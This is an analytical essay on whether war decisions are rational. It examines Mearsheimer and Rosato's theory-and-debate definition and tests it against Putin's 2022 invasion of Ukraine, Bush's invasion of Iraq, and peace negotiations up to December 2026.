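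Overconfidence is especially relevant to war, because two overconfident governments can both expect to win. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman collected more than 60,000 judgements from nearly 2,000 national security officials, who estimated the chances that various statements were true. When they were 90 percent sure, they were right less than 60 percent of the time. If a cabinet needed a 70 percent chance of success to justify an attack and its advisers reported 90 percent, it could easily start a war that its own standards ruled out. Short training made the officials' estimates more accurate, so at least part of their overconfidence was a correctable habit.

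Joshua Kertzer's *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022) combined 162 comparisons from experiments run on both political elites and the public. The two groups usually responded in similar ways, and Kertzer concluded that political scientists had exaggerated the gap. Where elites held different opinions on foreign policy, much of the difference came from demographic differences such as education and sex, rather than from expertise. Samples of elites are often small, so some experiments could have missed a real difference. Still, critics can no longer dismiss a finding about ordinary people merely because leaders did not take part.

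Individuals also differ widely in ways that averages do not show. In *Homo Diplomaticus* (2017), Brian Rathbun, Kertzer and Mark Paradis studied which people behave like the player in a bargaining model. They expected such people to be self-interested and to enjoy working problems out, a trait they call epistemic motivation. In a laboratory bargaining game, selfish players with more epistemic motivation were better at adjusting their behaviour to how much power they had, but selfishness alone did not make people strategic.

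The three found the same contrast in the archives of 1920s Germany. Gustav Stresemann, the foreign minister, and his nationalist opponents all wanted to free the country from the terms imposed on it after the First World War. Stresemann recognised that Germany was weak and made concessions to get foreign troops out of the Rhineland, while the nationalists would not adapt their demands to Germany's position. An analyst who knew only the country's interests could have predicted Stresemann's diplomacy fairly well, but would have badly misjudged what the nationalists would have done in his place.

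## Russia's invasion of Ukraine and rationality judged by deliberation

European intelligence services misjudged Vladimir Putin in the winter of 2021–22 partly because they thought he was rational. They had the same information as the Americans about the Russian troops gathering around Ukraine, but they took the buildup for a bluff because the force looked far too small to hold a country of about 40 million people if many of them resisted. *The Phone Call* (Taipei Times, 2026), a reprint of a Guardian investigation, quotes the French ambassador in Kyiv as saying that "we differed in our analysis of what was in Putin's head". A Western service obtained Russian estimates that only 10 percent of Ukrainians would fight. A leader who believed that could order an invasion that better-informed people thought hopeless.

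After Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, many Western politicians concluded that Putin was irrational. The political scientists John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato disagree. In *How States Think* (2023), they argue that most states are rational most of the time. Their definition of rationality differs from both thin rationality and Elster's broad test.

### Credible theories and real debate

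UnHerd's *The Russian invasion was a rational act* (2023), an extract from the book, defines leaders as rational if they rely on a credible theory of how world politics works. A state is rational if its key policymakers also reach their decision through "robust and uninhibited debate". Under this definition, a policy can be rational even if it fails or is immoral.

A theory is credible if its assumptions are realistic, its logic holds together and history offers evidence for it. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *Realism meets reality* (2023), Mearsheimer and Rosato's list of credible theories includes several versions of realism, which explains states' behavior by their competition for power and security, and liberal theories such as the view that democracies do not fight each other. They consider theories of racial hierarchy not credible, along with Fearon's audience costs theory, which holds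 that leaders make threats believable by publicly staking their reputation on them.

*What Makes a State Rational?* (Gluck, 2023) explains that debate can take three forms. Policymakers may agree from the start, argue until they agree, or have one person settle an argument that the others cannot. A discussion in which people lie, withhold information or silence one another does not count as debate.

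Mearsheimer and Rosato reject expected utility as a standard because international politics is too uncertain for anyone to know the probabilities. *Mearsheimer's Rationality*, in The American Conservative, quotes their view that probabilities "must be objective". But Savage's version of the theory requires only that a leader's own probabilities be consistent. Mearsheimer and Rosato's objection is stronger if it means that a leader may have almost no grounds for choosing one probability over another. The cabinet that valued withdrawal at 0.2 should fight if its chance of winning is above 20 percent. If the evidence fits any chance from 10 to 40 percent, the calculation does not settle whether the cabinet should fight.

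A theory does not solve this problem. According to balance-of-power theory, a version of realism, states resist shifts in power towards their rivals. A cabinet that believes this will worry about a neighbour's growing army, but it still needs some idea of its chances of success before it can choose between attacking now and building up its own forces. Gluck likewise finds it unclear how reasoning from theory and evidence differs from estimating what is likely.

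Mearsheimer and Rosato examined ten decisions that other scholars had called irrational, including Germany's in July 1914 and Japan's in 1941, and judged all ten rational. They judged four other decisions irrational. Fourteen hand-picked decisions cannot show how most states behave. The ten hard cases would still be impressive if the verdicts were secure, but the case studies are short. Engelsberg Ideas points out that the one defending the American decision to advance into North Korea in 1950 doesn't mention Douglas MacArthur, the general in command.

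### Why Putin passes and Bush fails

Mearsheimer and Rosato argue that Putin relied on balance-of-power theory. In his speech announcing the invasion, he called NATO's expansion a threat to "the very existence of our state". William Burns, then the American ambassador in Moscow, reported in 2008 that he could find nobody in the Russian elite who saw Ukrainian membership of NATO as anything but a direct challenge. In December 2021 Russia proposed that Ukraine stay neutral and that NATO pull its forces in eastern Europe back to their 1997 positions. As evidence of debate, Mearsheimer and Rosato cite the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, who said that Russia's decision-making mechanism was "fully employed". They accept that Putin made the final decision with a handful of like-minded confidants, but consider that normal in a crisis.

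They judge that George W. Bush's decision to invade Iraq in 2003 fails their standards for both theory and debate. They accept some of the ideas behind it, such as the theory that democracies keep peace with each other, but reject the beliefs that the United States could create a democracy by force and that democracy would then spread to Iraq's neighbours. Law & Liberty's *Adding Aristotle to Foreign Policy* reports that they put the success rate of earlier American attempts to impose democracy at 3 percent. They also argue that Vice President Dick Cheney and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld shut down discussion of what would happen after Baghdad fell.

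Other accounts support the charge about debate. According to Inkstick's *The Iraq War Wasn't Simply a Mistake*, the administration never held a National Security Council meeting or wrote an options paper on whether to invade. Duck of Minerva quotes a review of Robert Draper's 2020 history of the decision, which found "no 'process' of any kind".

Whether the charge about theory holds depends on why Bush invaded Iraq, which scholars dispute. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides them into two schools. The security school thinks he wanted to protect the United States from weapons of mass destruction and terrorists, while the hegemony school thinks he wanted to preserve and extend American dominance, partly by spreading democracy. If the security school is right, Bush mainly believed that a state should strike a dangerous rival before it grows stronger, and Mearsheimer and Rosato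 accept that reasoning from Putin.

The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo made a similar objection in a review of the book. Mearsheimer, Rosato and Yarhi-Milo continued the argument in *Thinking Like a State* (2023). Mearsheimer and Rosato reply that events before 2003 had discredited the theories about imposing and spreading democracy. That is a good reason to reject those theories, but it does not show that Bush would have stayed out of Iraq without them.

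### How much debate there was in Moscow

Yarhi-Milo also objects that the definition gives no way to tell a real debate from a ritual. On 21 February 2022, Putin held a televised meeting of his Security Council and asked whether anyone had a different opinion. Walker reports in *Kremlin Ominous Words From An Isolated, Angry Putin* that nobody answered. Mearsheimer and Rosato respond that there is no evidence that Putin drove out dissenters, because no minister or top general lost his job before the war. But there would also be no dissenters to dismiss if officials were too frightened to object.

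Later reporting suggests that many of the officials were frightened and that most did not know the plan. The Moscow Times' *Nothing Stood in the Way of Putin Invading Ukraine* (2026) says that Russia's financial chiefs got only a general warning, about 24 hours ahead. The Intercept (2022) reports that Putin had sidelined his foreign policy advisers. Hvylya's *Kozak tried to talk Putin out of war*, which relays the Guardian's findings, says that one official, Dmitry Kozak, a deputy head of Putin's administration, told Putin that an invasion would be a disaster. The broadcast left out his objection. Even then, Kozak did not know whether Putin meant to attack the whole country or only the Donbas, the eastern region where Russia had backed separatists since 2014.

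Two of the Guardian's sources said that Lavrov did not know either, according to razomua.media's *The Guardian and the CIA*. If they are right, Mearsheimer and Rosato's main witness to the debate took no part in it. Withholding information also disqualifies a debate under their own rules, so the invasion appears to fail their test. They could answer that the few men who knew were the only key policymakers and agreed from the start. But any dictator could then pass the test by confiding only in people who agree with him. This reporting warrants some caution because much of it comes from unnamed insiders who may now want to distance themselves from the war.

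A rational decision also probably does not require a debate. Roberts (2023), a historian sympathetic to the book, points out that Stalin weighed his options mainly in his own head, while Leonid Brezhnev held real discussions in the Politburo. Roberts doubts that this difference alone makes Stalin's foreign policy less rational than Brezhnev's.

Debate also does not reliably correct mistakes. Suppose each of five advisers has a 70 percent chance of judging a war's prospects correctly. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 84 percent of the time. If all five rely on the same intelligence report, they will be right only 70 percent of the time, however freely they argue. Kertzer and three colleagues ran three large experiments on biases that can make people more willing to fight, such as taking risks to avoid a loss. Groups were as biased as individuals, whether or not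 they had a leader, and diverse groups did about as well as uniform ones. Mearsheimer and Rosato object that people answering survey questions for a small reward are more careless than leaders deciding on war. That may be true, but they do not test their assumption that debate among leaders removes bias.

### What the definition leaves open

The list of credible theories is so broad that opposite policies can both count as rational. Mearsheimer has long blamed NATO's expansion for provoking Russia, yet he and Rosato count the decision to expand as rational because its supporters relied on credible liberal theories. They defend this breadth and say that their book is not an argument for realism. But they also argue that leaders need to assume their rivals are rational to predict their actions. Knowing that a rival has a credible theory is not much help if a realist would expect trouble from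 an alliance and a liberal would join it. The American Conservative's reviewer found no clear standard of credibility beyond Mearsheimer and Rosato's own opinions. Kertzer, in *How Political Psychologists Think* (2024), also finds conceptual problems with the idea and thinks the two claim more than their evidence can support.

The definition puts few limits on goals. Mearsheimer and Rosato require a state to put its own survival first but let it rank its other goals as it likes. The survival requirement makes their theory partly thick, and it is hard to reconcile with their verdict on Japan, whose navy chief said the country would rather go down fighting than surrender. Another objection, made in Engelsberg Ideas, is that a regime and its country can have different interests in survival. Because a state can rank its other goals freely, Putin could be rational whether he wanted a buffer against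 NATO, an empire or a place in history. Gluck complains that Mearsheimer and Rosato ignore Putin's public hostility to a separate Ukrainian identity.

### Four explanations of the invasion

Scholars and officials have explained Putin's decision to invade by fear of NATO, by national ideology and a wish for status, by false expectations of a quick victory, and by concern for his own rule. These explanations are compatible, but each, taken alone, implies something different about how the war could end.

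| Explanation | Why the war would continue | Terms Putin should accept |
|---|---|---|
| **Fear of NATO** | Neither side trusts the other to keep a settlement | A neutral Ukraine with a limited army and no Western troops; most territory is negotiable |
| **Ideology and status** | Ukraine is still independent of Russia | Control over Ukraine's land, politics or culture; neutrality is not enough |
| **False expectations** | Putin still overrates his chances | Terms that match the military balance, once he understands it |
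| **Personal rule** | Peace looks more dangerous to him than war | Almost anything he can present at home as a victory |

If Putin feared NATO, he faced a commitment problem, because Ukraine could not bind its future governments to stay neutral. In *Now or never* (2022), Roberts argues that Putin decided to invade before NATO's position in Ukraine became too strong for Russia to risk a war. In November 2021 Burns, by then director of the CIA, telephoned Putin to warn him against invading. Putin complained about an American warship in the Black Sea whose missiles could reach him within minutes.

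Other evidence counts against fear of NATO as the main motive. Ukraine had no prospect of joining the alliance soon, though its military ties with the West were growing. Some CIA analysts think Putin probably decided on the invasion in the first half of 2020. If so, Russia's proposals of December 2021 may have been a pretext. In January 2022 the United States refused to rule out Ukrainian membership but offered talks on missiles and military exercises, although Mearsheimer and Rosato say it rejected the proposals out of hand. In September 2022 Reuters reported that Kozak had reached a provisional deal around the start of the war to keep Ukraine out of NATO, and that Putin turned it down. The Kremlin denied the report. Russia did not attack Finland when it joined NATO in 2023, though this roughly doubled the alliance's land border with Russia. A realist can reply that Ukraine matters more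 to Russia's defence, and that Russia's army was already fighting in Ukraine.

The case for ideology begins with an essay Putin published in July 2021, which traced the history of Russia and Ukraine back to the ninth century and called their peoples one. Mearsheimer and Rosato quote its statement that Ukraine's future is "up to its citizens to decide". But the essay also says that "true sovereignty of Ukraine is possible only in partnership with Russia", which severely limits what those citizens could decide. In a speech on 21 February 2022, Putin denied that Ukraine had a historical right to exist. That June he compared himself to Peter the Great, the tsar who made Russia a major European power, and said that he too had to take back Russian land. These statements were public, so they could be justifications for a war he wanted for other reasons. However, a leader who wanted only to reassure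 the West that his aims were limited had good reason not to make them.

False expectations are the best documented of the four. By early 2022 the Americans knew that Russia planned to land troops at an airport outside Kyiv and was drawing up lists of Ukrainians to run the country and others to intern or kill. The CIA and Britain's MI6 also expected Russia to win quickly, so Putin's belief that he could take Kyiv was not absurd. His apparent belief that he could then hold the country was much less well founded. If only 10 percent of Ukrainians fought, about 4 million people would face an invading force of fewer than 200,000. Balance-of-power theory does not predict how many people will resist an occupation, so Putin could have had a credible theory and still made this mistake. His belief fails Elster's broad test if he could easily have learned better and did not try.

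Putin's concern for keeping power is the hardest motive to establish. In 2020 he changed the constitution so that he could stay in office after 2024. That year there were also huge protests against the ruler of neighbouring Belarus, and Russian agents poisoned Alexei Navalny, Putin's most popular opponent. The political scientists Robert Person and Michael McFaul argued in 2022 that Putin feared a successful democracy in Ukraine because Russians might want one too. But by the end of 2021 Navalny was in prison and no rival was close to removing Putin, so he does not appear to have invaded to save his position. A personal wish to be remembered as a great leader fits the evidence better, though it is hard to separate from his ideas about Russia.

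### What the negotiations reveal

At talks in Istanbul in March 2022, Ukraine offered permanent neutrality in return for security guarantees from the major powers. If Putin mainly feared NATO, this was close to what he wanted. The two sides then disagreed over how Ukraine would protect itself. Russia wanted a veto over any help from the guarantors and a limit of 85,000 soldiers on Ukraine's army, while Ukraine proposed 250,000. Fear of a hostile Ukraine could explain both demands, but not Russia's demand that Ukraine repeal laws on history and national identity, which fits the ideological explanation better.

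If Russia had invaded only because it misjudged Ukraine's strength, it should have lowered its demands as it learned more, as Saddam Hussein did in 1991. Russia did withdraw from around Kyiv in spring 2022. But that September, while his army was retreating in the north-east, Putin announced the annexation of four Ukrainian regions, including land Russia did not hold. In June 2024 he demanded that Ukraine withdraw from all four and give up on joining NATO. The annexation made a compromise more dangerous for him at home, because he would have to hand over territory that was now Russian under Russian law. Concern for his rule may therefore explain his later refusals to compromise better than it explains the invasion.

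In December 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky offered to drop Ukraine's bid to join NATO in return for binding security guarantees from the United States and Europe. The offer did not end the dispute, and fear of NATO could be part of the reason. A guarantee strong enough to protect Ukraine may seem to Putin equivalent to NATO membership. If, for example, Ukraine would not trust a ceasefire backed by fewer than 20,000 Western soldiers, and Russia would rather fight than accept more than 5,000, they could not agree on a ceasefire even if they had settled the entire border.

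Russian, Ukrainian and American negotiators met in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November 2026. They agreed on a large prisoner exchange but made no progress on a ceasefire, territory or long-term guarantees, according to Xinhua's *No Russia-U.S.-Ukraine talks by year-end* (2026). Meduza's *Ukrainian negotiator says peace talks with Russia could produce a deal* (2026) reports that Davyd Arakhamia, a member of the Ukrainian delegation, said afterwards that a settlement was possible before the end of the year. On 7 December the Kremlin said it had no plans for another round that year, but that it was too early to call the process stalled.

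A commitment problem would explain the deadlock over guarantees. The deadlock over territory is harder to explain by fear of NATO alone, because Ukraine had already offered to stay out of NATO. But it does not prove that Putin wants the land for its own sake. Ukraine still held heavily fortified cities in the Donbas when it made that offer, and holding them would put either side in a better position to resume the war.

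Putin may also still be too optimistic. In late August, CIA director John Ratcliffe went to Moscow and reportedly urged Russia to make peace soon because its military and economic position was getting worse. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Putin planned to meet with CIA director but decided against it* (2026) cites one source's claim that Putin had set aside time to see Ratcliffe but changed his mind when he learned what Ratcliffe had come to say. If that is true, Putin may have been avoiding bad news. He may also have reasonably discounted it, because an American spy chief would want him to think he was losing.

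Both sides have reasons to wait. *Kremlin Says No New Ukraine Peace Talks Are Planned Before New Year* (2026) reports that Zelensky plans to ask for more military aid from the new Congress, which Democrats will control from 3 January. A Russian leader who expected that aid to arrive and make a difference would have a reason to settle first. Putin has not settled, which suggests that he doubts the aid will change much, or that he cares more about his demands than about how the delay will affect his army.

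European governments are trying to make a settlement easier to trust. On 4 December their officials met Ukrainian and American officials, and the European Commission called the three sides "fully aligned" (Fenbert (2026), *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions*). *Europe outlines framework for Russia peace talks, develops sanctions 'snapback' mechanism* (Nowakowsky, 2026) describes a proposal for separate working groups on territory, ceasefire monitoring, guarantees for Ukraine and European security. The snapback mechanism would restore sanctions if Russia broke the agreement, which would give Russia a reason to comply without the West having to station soldiers in Ukraine. But it would restrain only Russia. If Putin invaded because he could not trust Ukraine to stay neutral, he will also want assurance that a later Ukrainian government will not invite Western forces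 in.
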